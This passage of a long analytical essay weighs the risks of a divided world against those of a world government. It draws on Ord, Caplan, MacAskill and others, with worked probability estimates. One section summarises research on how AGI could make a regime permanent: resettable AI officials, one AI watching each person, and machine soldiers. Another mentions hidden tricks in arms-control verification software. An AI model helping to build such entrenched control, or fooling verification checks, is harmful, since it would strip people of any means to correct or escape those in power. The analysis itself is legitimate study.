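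The slower economy ends up ahead. But if the crash came only once in 1,000 years, the faster one would end up well ahead. The argument therefore depends on how often empires collapse. Ko and colleagues did not test whether the collapses reduced the number of inventions.

Europe's worst disaster of the period was the Black Death, which spread across almost the whole continent in the fourteenth century. Europe's division into more than a hundred states did little to stop it.

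### Hoffman's military tournament

Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, explains one kind of innovation, the improvement of gunpowder weapons. The Chinese invented gunpowder, but by the eighteenth century Europeans had the best guns. In a review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Scheidel (2017) pointed out that war used to be common everywhere, so competition alone can't be the reason. Hoffman argues that Europe's rulers were in a winner-take-all tournament, which led them to spend heavily on guns and learn from using them. Another review, in H-France, describes the result as a culture of continuous warfare.

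A simple contest shows why it matters that rivals are evenly matched. Two rulers fight for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of all the soldiers. If a soldier costs each ruler 1, each does best by hiring 25, for a total of 50. If one ruler has to pay 3 per soldier, that ruler hires about 6 and the other about 19, for a total of 25. The weaker ruler then expects to gain about 6 from war after paying for soldiers, and so would stay home if taking part cost another 10. With half as many soldiers, or no war at all, there is much less chance to learn how to make better guns.

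China often had no equal nearby. According to a third review, EH.Net's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman attributes China's falling behind to low taxes, the cost of defending against nomads, which left less for the navy, and uneven investment in gunpowder, rather than to its turn inward in the fifteenth century. Ko and colleagues count the same light taxes as a benefit of unity. Both can be right, since light taxes spare the people but leave the government less to spend on cannon.

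Better guns do not amount to general progress, but military work sometimes had civilian uses. John Wilkinson's machine for boring cannon also made accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. Hoffman lists the Industrial Revolution among the consequences of the tournament, along with colonialism and the slave trade.

A comparison that counts only European inventions leaves out the harm from rivalry, much of which fell on people outside Europe. Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* says that Europeans conquered or colonized more than 80% of the world between 1492 and 1914, and that many former colonies still suffer from poverty and slow growth as a result. European slave traders shipped about 12 million Africans across the Atlantic. Within Europe, the Thirty Years War was as deadly as the worst wars in China.

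### Cases that don't fit

Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before it industrialized. Ko and colleagues count 37 European states in the year 600 and 114 in 1300, but China was more economically developed for much of that time. Southeast Asia was even more divided than Europe but did not industrialize first. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that the medium size of Europe's states may have mattered, since Southeast Asian states were often tiny and fragile. If so, innovation benefited from having several capable states, and adding more borders could make things worse.

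China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is the best-known case of innovation in a large empire. Its people developed movable type, gunpowder weapons, paper money and the use of the compass at sea. But the Song always had rival states. From 1005 they paid the neighboring Liao empire in silver and silk to keep the peace, and after 1127 they held only the south. Song China therefore shows that a very large state can be inventive, but not that a state without rivals can be.

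Fourteenth-century China is a better example for defenders of unity. Jones himself remarked, in a line Ko and colleagues quote, that China came "within a hair's breadth of industrializing in the fourteenth century", and one government ruled China for most of that century. But a single regime held China for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years before the republic. Some periods of division support Hume, above all the Warring States period, when rival courts competed for advisers and several of China's great schools of philosophy took shape.

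Unions have also done well in modern times. England and Scotland merged their parliaments in 1707, and Britain began to industrialize later in the century. Hume was writing in Scotland 35 years after it gave up its own parliament. The United States and present-day China govern huge populations and produce a great deal of new technology. A large union has more potential inventors and a bigger market for what they make. But the United States and China also have strong foreign rivals, and American states still compete with one another.

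The Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain. Britain had competing neighbors, but it also had coal near the surface, high wages, colonies and a strong parliament. Every later country could copy the British, so historians have no independent second case to compare and can't tell which of these mattered most.

### What would carry over to a world state

Europe was divided into separate states, but its scholars shared Latin, printed books and a postal network, and Hume assumed that neighbors exchanged ideas. A world federation could keep much of this exchange if regions controlled their own universities and publishers and could shelter one another's critics, though Somin's worry that federal limits would erode applies here too. Even independent states may not offer enough variety if Hanson is right about cultural drift.

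No empire has ever covered the world, so each could learn from outsiders. Japan was united and nearly closed to foreigners for two centuries before American warships arrived in 1853. It then industrialized within a few decades, because other countries had already worked out how. A world state would have no other country to copy, so the history of past empires may understate how long it could stagnate.

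History also makes a world state look worse than it would be. The shocks that Ko and colleagues emphasize came largely from invaders, which a world state would not face. In their model, an empire with no outside threat spends nothing on defense and grows faster than rival states do. Civil wars would remain a danger, and the eighth-century An Lushan Rebellion, among the deadliest in Chinese history, began with one of the empire's own generals. But China's collapses do not show that a world government would collapse as often.

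The benefits of Europe's wars carry over least. European rulers could learn from one war and improve their guns for the next because none of those wars could end civilization. A war fought with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens might leave no one to learn from it. This is a good reason to value competition in science, trade and government more than competition in arms, but the two are hard to separate completely. Leiden was a safe place to print Galileo's book partly because the Dutch had spent decades fighting for independence from Spain.

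## Whether either outcome would be permanent

A war that killed a billion people would be a disaster, and so would a world government that stopped progress for a thousand years. But longtermists would consider either one comparable to extinction only if humanity never recovered.

### Ord's test

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorted existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form. His examples in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books were survivors who can never be more than foragers on a ruined planet, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

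A dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without lasting forever. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord accepted that every such regime must end eventually and judged it by humanity's prospects afterward. The regime was an existential catastrophe if people have become much more likely to collapse or go extinct than to recover, and only a "dark age" if all of humanity's chances are still open. 80,000 Hours thinks most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual, but by Ord's test some could still be existential catastrophes.

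Part of the test is whether the regime ends before humanity does. Suppose that each year there is a chance *r* that people get free of it and a chance *h* that something kills everyone first. The chance that they get free in time is:

*r* / (*r* + *h*)

Ord put the risk from natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. If nothing else threatened humanity and the regime had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year, people would almost certainly outlive it:

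0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 99.9%

If the regime's chance of ending were only 1 in 10 million per year, the chance that it would end before humanity went extinct would be about 9%. A tyranny could last for thousands of years and still be a temporary dark age. But if the shorter-lived regime also ran careless weapons laboratories that added a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, its chance of ending before extinction would fall to about 50%.

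### Recovering from a war

The same test applies to war. According to a review by Chivers in *The Spectator*, Ord thinks a nuclear war would probably not have been an existential catastrophe. Even if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun and ruined harvests in most of the world, he expects New Zealand and south-eastern Australia to survive with most of their technology and institutions. Nobody is likely to target New Zealand, and the sea would protect both places from the worst of the cold.

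*Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* replies that New Zealand might collapse too. World trade would suddenly stop, more than a billion people might try to get in, and desperate governments might attack. The essay describes technological and economic recovery as fairly likely, but the return of democracy and the abolition of slavery as much less certain. It quotes the researcher Nick Beckstead, who guessed in 2015 that civilization was significantly more likely than not to recover fully. But Beckstead also compared humanity to a sapling whose owner has hardly any experience with saplings. If the tree lost 40% of its branches, the owner could not be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood.

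Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, concluded that survivors could industrialize again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. The study now carries a label calling it outdated, but a slow recovery would not have to be fatal. Even if it took 10,000 years, the natural risk at Ord's rate would add up to only:

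1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

A small, poor population would be easier to wipe out, so the real figure would be higher. The survivors would also have to live through the reinvention of dangerous weapons, possibly under worse governments than the ones that had failed.

A nuclear war that left one country functioning looks more like a dark age than an existential catastrophe. This conclusion depends on the weapon, because distance protects a country such as New Zealand much better from missiles aimed elsewhere than from an engineered pathogen that travelers could bring in before anyone knew about it.

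### How a regime might stop changing

Governments have fallen because foreigners intervened, rulers grew old and died, new technology favored people with other values, or their subjects rebelled. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could feasibly help a regime remove all of these causes. It does not claim that this is likely.

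A lasting regime would first have to remember exactly what its founders wanted. Computers are very good at this, because they can compare several copies of a file and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a particular point. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong there is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 1 in 100,000. If the regime kept the copies on different continents and replaced damaged ones, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. The regime could also store whole minds instead of documents. William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American Constitution means.

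Next, the regime's AI officials would have to keep pursuing the founders' goals. They would need to learn about the world, which might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could restart an unchanged copy of the original AI whenever a hard case came up. It could give several copies the facts in different orders and check that they agreed. Fresh copies could supervise long-running ones, which the regime could reset often. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the others, because they cannot identify and rule out every way that values might drift. The step also assumes that people can make an AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which nobody knew how to do when the paper was written.

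Finally, for the regime to be permanent, nobody must be able to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world economically and militarily. Its soldiers and police would be machines that could not change sides, so people would lack the protection that Eastern Europeans had in 1989. If necessary, the regime could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year for each person. That is more than 600 times what Bostrom expected his freedom tags to cost. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost per person would fall to between $300 and $15,000 in ten years. The regime might also need far less surveillance if it only had to stop people from building powerful weapons, escaping into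 space and perhaps spreading certain ideas.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. A regime that feared new ideas could ban philosophy, and if it wanted to avoid decisions its founders had not foreseen, it could also ban new technology. Stagnation would help keep the lock-in in place, but it would also limit how long the regime could last. The sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, and a regime that had stopped developing technology too early might have no way to leave.

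### Lock-in escape velocity

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill, argues that events short of extinction could have effects that don't fade over time. Some people doubt this because societies have always kept changing. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always settles in one slot.

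He expects new technology to give rulers more control over the future. Besides using AI to enforce a constitution, they might live indefinitely or alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. Rulers might also design their subjects to love the regime. Such people would not need watching, so a permanent dictatorship would not have to be totalitarian.

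Free societies could make a similar mistake. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's moral views might end that progress.

MacAskill also expects fewer shocks from outside. At technological maturity there would be no new inventions to upset the existing order. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes, and a world government would have no rivals.

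A regime would not need all these advantages at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for 10 years and use the time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has invented the means of permanent control.

The idea depends on more than each period being longer than the last. Suppose that a regime has a 90% chance of getting through each one. Ten periods would take it to 10,230 years, but its chance of lasting that long would be:

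0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

With more periods the chance would keep falling toward zero. If instead the chance of failure halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime's chance of lasting forever would be:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%

A regime can therefore last indefinitely only if its risk of collapse falls fast enough. Hanson's argument about rot gives a reason to expect that risk to rise instead, at least for a government run by people.

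MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have permanent effects. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ in worth, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Both claims are judgments about every kind of lock-in, including a world that permanently secured free elections, so neither is an estimate of the risk of tyranny.

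MacAskill also questions whether extinction would leave the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even without one, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of space. Treating both chances as 50%, somebody would replace humanity about three times in four:

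1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

Nobody knows whether a species that replaced humans would be better or worse. But a world regime that lasted as long as the Earth could prevent another species from taking our place, and in that respect it might rule out more possible futures than extinction would.

### Hanson's doubts about stable values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson denied that immortality leads to world domination or stable values. Biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly and none has taken over. As evidence that values would not stay stable, he cited nations, firms and software, which never dies of old age but still rots. Hanson thought MacAskill's fears made sense only if a single AI suddenly became far more capable than everyone else, which he considered unlikely.

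Sandberg's finding that ending aging would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, reported by Finnveden and colleagues, supports Hanson here.

The comparison with software is less convincing. Programs rot as their owners adapt them, but a stored copy of the original does not change, and the regime that Finnveden and colleagues describe would keep going back to such a copy. The original might not understand a world that had changed, however. The regime could let its AI officials adapt and risk losing the founders' values, or it could stop the world from changing. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against a regime that wants to grow forever, but much weaker against one that is willing to stagnate.

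Hanson added that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as the most likely exception to permanent lock-in. But a lock-in that ended after a billion years could still meet Ord's test, because that could be most of the time complex life has left on Earth.

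### Futures that nobody chose

Competition between states can also have permanent results. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Assadi, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly all hunter-gatherers died, moved away or became farmers themselves. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one had chosen it.

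That result was not permanent, because the industrial revolution later transformed farming societies. Assadi suggests two ways a future result could be permanent. If technology stopped advancing, the practices that worked best at that level of technology might keep their advantage forever. Or competition might change what people and their successors want. Even if they later gained control of their future, they would choose it according to values that competition had shaped.

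Both possibilities are speculative. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves, so that those best at their jobs become the most common. These minds might lose whatever did not help them compete, even consciousness in an extreme case suggested by Bostrom. In space, settlers who used every resource to produce more settlers might gradually crowd out those who wanted anything else.

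Countries today can often keep policies that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer. But Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary. People now earn far more than they need to survive, so they can do things that don't help them compete. Technology also changes so fast that the most competitive practices rarely have time to spread everywhere. Both protections from competition would weaken if progress stopped, so a world of rival states that had also stopped advancing might be especially likely to end up with a future nobody wanted.

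### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that help people compete but that almost nobody wants. States could coordinate without one, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licenses, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Defense could also become so strong that a society could ignore its rivals. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had this kind of protection until farming peoples built ships that could reach them.

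If competition always wins when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defense)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Assadi gives no figures, but if the three probabilities were 60%, 50% and 50%, the result would be 15%. If all three were equal, each would have to be below about 22% for the result to be under 1%. The formula leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct first, and including it would lower the result.

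An evolutionary future could be good or bad, and Assadi leaves the question open. Competition helped produce the modern world, which contains much that people value. But what spreads best is not necessarily good, so humanity could lose most of its potential without anyone intending it. The researcher Allan Dafoe calls this "value erosion".

A world government would prevent value erosion only for as long as it lasted. Assadi notes that if it broke up after a million years, competition could shape nearly all the remaining time. A world government would have to be permanent to solve the problem for good, and permanence is what Caplan fears. Assadi recognizes this danger and suggests that coordination among states may be more promising.

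Coordination might become permanent too. MacAskill thinks two countries could agree to build AI systems that enforced a treaty between them indefinitely. Each would first have to be sure the other had not tampered with those systems. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to hide a trick in software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country that cheated this way could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

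Strong defenses would preserve whatever division of territory existed when they became possible. Forethought thinks this could happen once people settle other star systems, because the distances are enormous and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds and threaten to destroy whatever an invader wanted. The first group to claim each system might then keep it forever, whether it was free or tyrannical. If tyrants held three of ten equal shares, the loss would be permanent but partial, whereas a single world tyranny could take everything.

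### Which outcomes people could reverse

Hanson guesses that values would converge faster under central control than through competition. This seems right, since a world authority could impose one set of rules within a generation. Slower convergence through competition would give people more time to notice what they were losing and agree on limits. Hanson suspects that many people favor central control because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition.

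However, one ruler's decision may be easier to undo than the results of competition. MacAskill notes that a world dictator could choose to give up power later, even if most would not. Nobody can end a worldwide competition alone, because anyone who stops competing may lose.

A war that leaves at least one working country is the most plausibly reversible of the outcomes considered here. This assumes that the survivors keep enough knowledge to rebuild, and that nobody uses the recovery to impose a lasting regime. A world government run by aging people with human soldiers could also be temporary. It might last longer than any past tyranny because it would have no free neighbors, but a new leader could still relax it or an army could refuse its orders. It would be much harder to reverse if obedient machines replaced its officials and soldiers. The results of competition would be hardest to undo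 once people's values had changed, or once settlers had spread too far for anyone to reach an agreement with all of them.

Whether a world government would become permanent therefore depends heavily on when it formed. If it formed centuries before anyone could build such machines, it would have many chances to fall or reform, but if it formed shortly before, it might need to survive only a few decades until it could make itself permanent.

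## How the authors weigh the two costs

A step that makes permanent tyranny less likely may make a fatal war more likely, and vice versa. To judge such a step, people need to estimate the expected harm of each outcome, which is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. Caplan ended his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book with a question economists like to ask one another, "What's your p?" Someone who puts one risk at 2% and another at 0.1% shows which worries them more, which they wouldn't do by calling both "serious".

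Bostrom has not given a probability for the vulnerable world hypothesis, and Hanson and Thiel have not given one for the world governments they fear. Thiel calls a totalitarian world government "at least as scary" as other existential risks, which could mean that it is at least as likely, at least as bad, or both.

### The published estimates

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Cheap, accurate genetic tests for personality would lower his estimate to 3% if parents controlled their use and raise it to 10% if governments regulated them heavily. The number of countries would change his estimate far more, to 0.1% if it does not fall over the thousand years and to 25% if it falls to one.

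In 2022, Hilton wrote for 80,000 Hours that the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" was much lower than Caplan's 5%. But Caplan had estimated the chance of a regime that lasts a thousand years, which is easier to achieve than a perpetual one, so they may not have disagreed much.

Clare introduced a new profile in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). The researcher David Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, reported that it put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later version, says that 80,000 Hours had already updated the article in response to feedback. The 80,000 Hours profile now multiplies three guesses for roughly the next century. They are a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

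0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%

That is about ninety times the figure Althaus reported. Althaus himself thought there was perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a substantial part of the future and cause astronomical suffering.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* breaks down Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe of any kind over the next hundred years. Ord gave 1 in 10 to AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 to nuclear war. He gave no separate figure for tyranny, but included dystopias in a 1 in 50 estimate that also covers four other dangers, including nanotechnology and hostile aliens. Great-power war adds more than one percentage point of existential risk. In February 2024, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons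 had risen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. He did not publish new numbers because none had moved very far.

MacAskill gave his estimates in an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*. According to *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a critical review, he put the chance of stagnation this century at 35% and the chance of an AI takeover at 3%, and thought most of the risk came from a hot or cold war between great powers. The 35% is for a slowdown that might end, not for permanent stagnation. The reviewer put stagnation at 5% and an AI takeover at 35%.

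| Author | Event | Period | Estimate | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | World totalitarian government arises and lasts at least 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 5% | 0.5% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of countries does not fall | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number falls to one | 1,000 years | 25% | 2.8% |
| Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | Perpetual totalitarianism | 1,000 years | "Much lower" than 5% | – |
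| Clare's first version, reported by Althaus | Totalitarian regime controls the world indefinitely | Not reported | 1 in 30,000 | – |
| Clare's current version, for 80,000 Hours | Someone defeats all rivals and makes their rule permanent | About a century | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Althaus | Totalitarian or fanatical regime holds part of the future and causes vast suffering | No limit | Perhaps over 1% | – |
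| Ord | Any existential catastrophe | A century | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Ord | Dystopias and four other dangers combined | A century | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Ord | Existential risk added by great-power war | A century | Over 1 point | Over 1 point |
| Clare | War seriously damages the long-term future | This century | 0.05% to 2% | 0.05% to 2% |
| MacAskill | Stagnation, perhaps temporary | This century | 35% | 35% |
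| *My take on What We Owe the Future* | Stagnation, perhaps temporary | This century | 5% | 5% |

MacAskill's 35% is probably out of date, because he told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that human-level AI might be only a few years away.

### Comparing the estimates over a century

Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years, while most of the others cover about a hundred. If the risk is the same in every century, his figure for one century is:

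1 − 0.95⁰·¹ ≈ 0.5%

Caplan's 5% estimate of the risk of tyranny, the best-known by a libertarian, works out to 0.5% over a century, close to the 0.3% given by Clare, a longtermist. Ord, also a longtermist, puts dystopias and four other dangers together at 2%, which is consistent with either figure.

The conversion instead widens the gap between Caplan's estimate and Ord's total. One in six is about three times 5%, but it is more than thirty times Caplan's estimate when both cover the same period. The conversion also assumes that the danger is spread evenly over time. If the tools for permanent rule arrive this century, most of Caplan's 5% might fall in the next few decades.

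### When unification would be worth the risk

Caplan's figures allow a rough test of whether the world should unite. Suppose that tyranny and extinction are equally bad, and that a world government would remove every other existential risk. A united world then has a 75% chance of getting through the thousand years without catastrophe. A divided world has to avoid a 0.1% chance of tyranny and also survive ten centuries of other risks, each with a probability *r*. The two worlds are equally safe when:

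0.999 × (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.75, so *r* ≈ 2.8%

The badness of an outcome here is how far it falls short of a free world that survives. Unification does more harm than good if the other risks in a divided world add up to less than 2.8% a century. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change in assumptions | Risk per century at which unification breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Tyranny is a tenth as bad as extinction | 0.25% |
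| Tyranny is half as bad | 1.3% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad | 6.7% |
| World government removes only half of the other risks | 5.5% |
| World government removes only a tenth of them | 23% |
| The other risks last three centuries, but the government lasts ten | 9.1% |
| The other risks last one century, but the government lasts ten | 25% |

If tyranny were four times as bad as extinction, a 25% chance of tyranny would be as bad as certain extinction, so no reduction in other risks could justify accepting that chance.

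On Ord's numbers, unification can look worthwhile even if it reduces risk only modestly. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century for ten centuries, a world government would have to cut it by only about a seventh, from 16.7% to 14.2%, to be worthwhile. This ignores the small part of Ord's total that comes from tyranny. Ending great-power war would be enough alone only if war adds at least 2.4 percentage points of risk per century, and Ord said only that it adds more than one.

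But Ord told 80,000 Hours that a period this dangerous could last only "a handful of centuries", because humanity would either fail or bring the risk down. If the period lasted three centuries, the world government would have to cut the risk by half to break even, because it would remain for another seven centuries with little left to protect people from. If people could dissolve it once the danger had passed, the break-even point would go back to about 2.8%.

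Caplan's figures are hard to reconcile. If a 25% chance of tyranny under world government contributes at most 5% overall, then world government has at most a 20% chance of emerging. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he says that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If its chance is at least 50%, then either the overall contribution should be at least 12.5%, or the chance of tyranny under world government should be at most 10%. If that chance is 10%, unification would break even at a risk of about 1% a century.

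### Why 25% is not the effect of uniting

Even if Caplan's figures were consistent, they would not show what would happen if today's governments decided to unite. The 25% is the chance of tyranny given that the number of countries has somehow fallen to one, and that chance depends on how it fell.

Ord made a similar distinction about climate change. Countries made the world safer by cutting their emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Scientists also found that extreme warming is less likely than they had feared, which showed that the world had been safer all along. In the same way, learning that the world will one day have a single government would raise the estimated risk of tyranny partly because it would suggest that someone had conquered everyone else.

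*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways that very rapid technological growth could lead to global government. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger institutions to manage the new technology and avoid a race. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the chance of lasting tyranny is 45% after a takeover but 5% after an agreement. The average is still Caplan's 25%, but governments considering an agreement should use the 5%, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.5% a century.

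In 2008 Caplan thought world government would come about democratically or not at all, so his 25% was then fairly close to an estimate for an agreement. He now expects world government to require several more world wars, so the 25% is harder to read that way.

The 0.1% figure has the same problem. It applies to worlds that keep at least as many countries as today for a thousand years, having avoided both conquest and any crisis that frightened governments into merging. Refusing to sign a treaty today would not guarantee that kind of future. A dangerous new weapon might push some states to unite, but it would still exist if they stayed apart, and it might help one of them conquer the others.

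Caplan's figure also leaves out tyrannies that rule only part of the world. Althaus estimated that autocratic regimes control perhaps 20% to 25% of the world economy and noted that they often cooperate. If they kept that share of the future forever, and it was worth nothing, the loss would equal the expected loss from a 20% to 25% chance of losing everything. Althaus called this a naive extrapolation, since the regimes might reform and many people living under them are doing fairly well. It still shows that the world could lose a lot to tyranny without ever having a world government.

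### Is tyranny worse than extinction?

Caplan noted that people are tempted to play down tyranny because it would probably leave most of its subjects alive, as even the Khmer Rouge did. He suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might still be worse than extinction, and quoted the passage in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describing a future world of nothing but fear, rage and triumph.

Unlike Orwell's tyranny, a lasting regime that bred obedient citizens, as Caplan imagined, would not need much violence. If all that matters is how people feel, such a world could be much better than an empty one. Someone who values freedom for its own sake might think the obedient world one of the worst possible futures, because nobody in it would want to escape.

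The regime in Caplan's estimate might also end. If only one in ten such regimes met Ord's test by permanently ruining humanity's prospects, a longtermist could treat the average regime as about a tenth as bad as extinction. The break-even point would then be 0.25% a century. But this would treat the other nine as harmless, although billions of people might spend their whole lives under each.

The answer also depends on how good the future would be without tyranny. This example assumes that the best possible future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a cruel tyranny −10. MacAskill said that Ord sees about an even chance of something close to the best future if humanity avoids catastrophe, so a free future would be worth about 50 on average. Tyranny would be 60 points worse than that and extinction 50 points worse, which makes tyranny 1.2 times as bad as extinction. MacAskill is less hopeful. In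 Forethought's *Better Futures*, he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving world to achieve less than 10% of what it could. If a free future is worth 10, tyranny would be 20 points worse and extinction 10 points worse, so tyranny would be twice as bad. With these numbers, the break-even point is about 3.5% a century for Ord and 6.7% for MacAskill.

So the less good people expect from a free future, the more reason they have to fear tyranny compared with extinction. The figure of −10 is only an example. Someone who expects little from a free world might also hope that a well-designed world government would do better.

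### How much do future people count?

In his 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan counted only people alive at the time. He valued a life at $10 million, a standard figure in economics, so a one-in-a-million risk to each of seven billion people meant an expected loss of 7,000 lives, worth $70 billion. He thought that risk was worth studying but not worth much worry. One reader objected that the end of civilization would also prevent a future that might last for billions of years.

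On the estimate that 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the objection raises the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to 100 million lives, about 14,000 times Caplan's figure. Under his method, 7,000 separate deaths also count the same as a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together, though a longtermist would consider the second far worse.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same distinction in a thought experiment described in The New York Review of Books. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because only the second would end the human future.

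Giving future people full weight makes both catastrophes much worse but doesn't settle which is worse. It doesn't automatically favor world government, since a permanent tyranny would harm future people too. It does weaken the case for a free but divided world that regularly suffers survivable wars, because the deaths in those wars are a small loss compared with the whole future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would take those deaths more seriously, but would have little reason to fear a tyranny that might begin in 2800.

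Caplan seems to give such distant dangers limited weight. He wrote that it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age just to avoid a small risk of being murdered by the secret police in a thousand years.

### Is liberty a value or a constraint?

That remark also suggests that Caplan weighs liberty against other things, since he would accept a slightly higher risk of tyranny in return for longer lives. On this view, lost liberty is part of the expected cost, perhaps with a very large weight.

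Other libertarians treat it as what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "side constraint", a limit on what anyone may do to people even for a very good purpose. Someone who thinks constant surveillance violates people's rights might reject Bostrom's freedom tags even if the tags were certain to save lives. Nozick left open whether a government could break these constraints to prevent a catastrophic moral horror, and human extinction would be one of the clearest examples of such a horror.

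A constraint on coercion does not clearly favor a divided world either. It would rule out forcing countries into a world state, but it would also rule out conscripting soldiers for an arms race or shutting people inside their own countries. A union that people joined voluntarily and could leave might violate fewer rights than many states do now.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok defended political liberty as valuable in itself, even if it makes people no safer, and as a means to better results. Evidence could show that it doesn't produce those results.

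### Do these guesses deserve any weight?

Caplan admitted that social science has less reliable regularities than physics, but he thought this was a poor excuse for taking social disasters less seriously than asteroids. He noted that people can measure IQ more accurately than creativity, but that a scientist would still rather lose a point of IQ than a creative spark.

That is a good reason to think about tyranny, but it doesn't make 5% a good estimate. Clare's result, for example, could be anywhere from 0.04% to 2.5% if each of his three guesses could be twice as high or half as high. Ord said that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way. The essay on those estimates calls even that surprisingly precise, and raises the possibility that some are wrong by a factor of ten to fifty.

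People can also trust published guesses more than they should. A reader of the review of MacAskill's book worried that people had settled on Ord's 1 in 6 too early and relied on it too much. The reviewer agreed that this happens, but preferred to keep publishing numbers and be more open about how uncertain they are. That seems right for a comparison like this one. Without numbers, nobody would have noticed that Caplan and Clare nearly agree, or that Caplan's estimates conflict with his forecast of world government.

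The calculation is more useful for finding out what matters than for deciding whether to unite. If a world government removed only a tenth of the other risks instead of all of them, the break-even point would rise from 2.8% to 23%, which is above Ord's total. The table doesn't include an estimate of that share.

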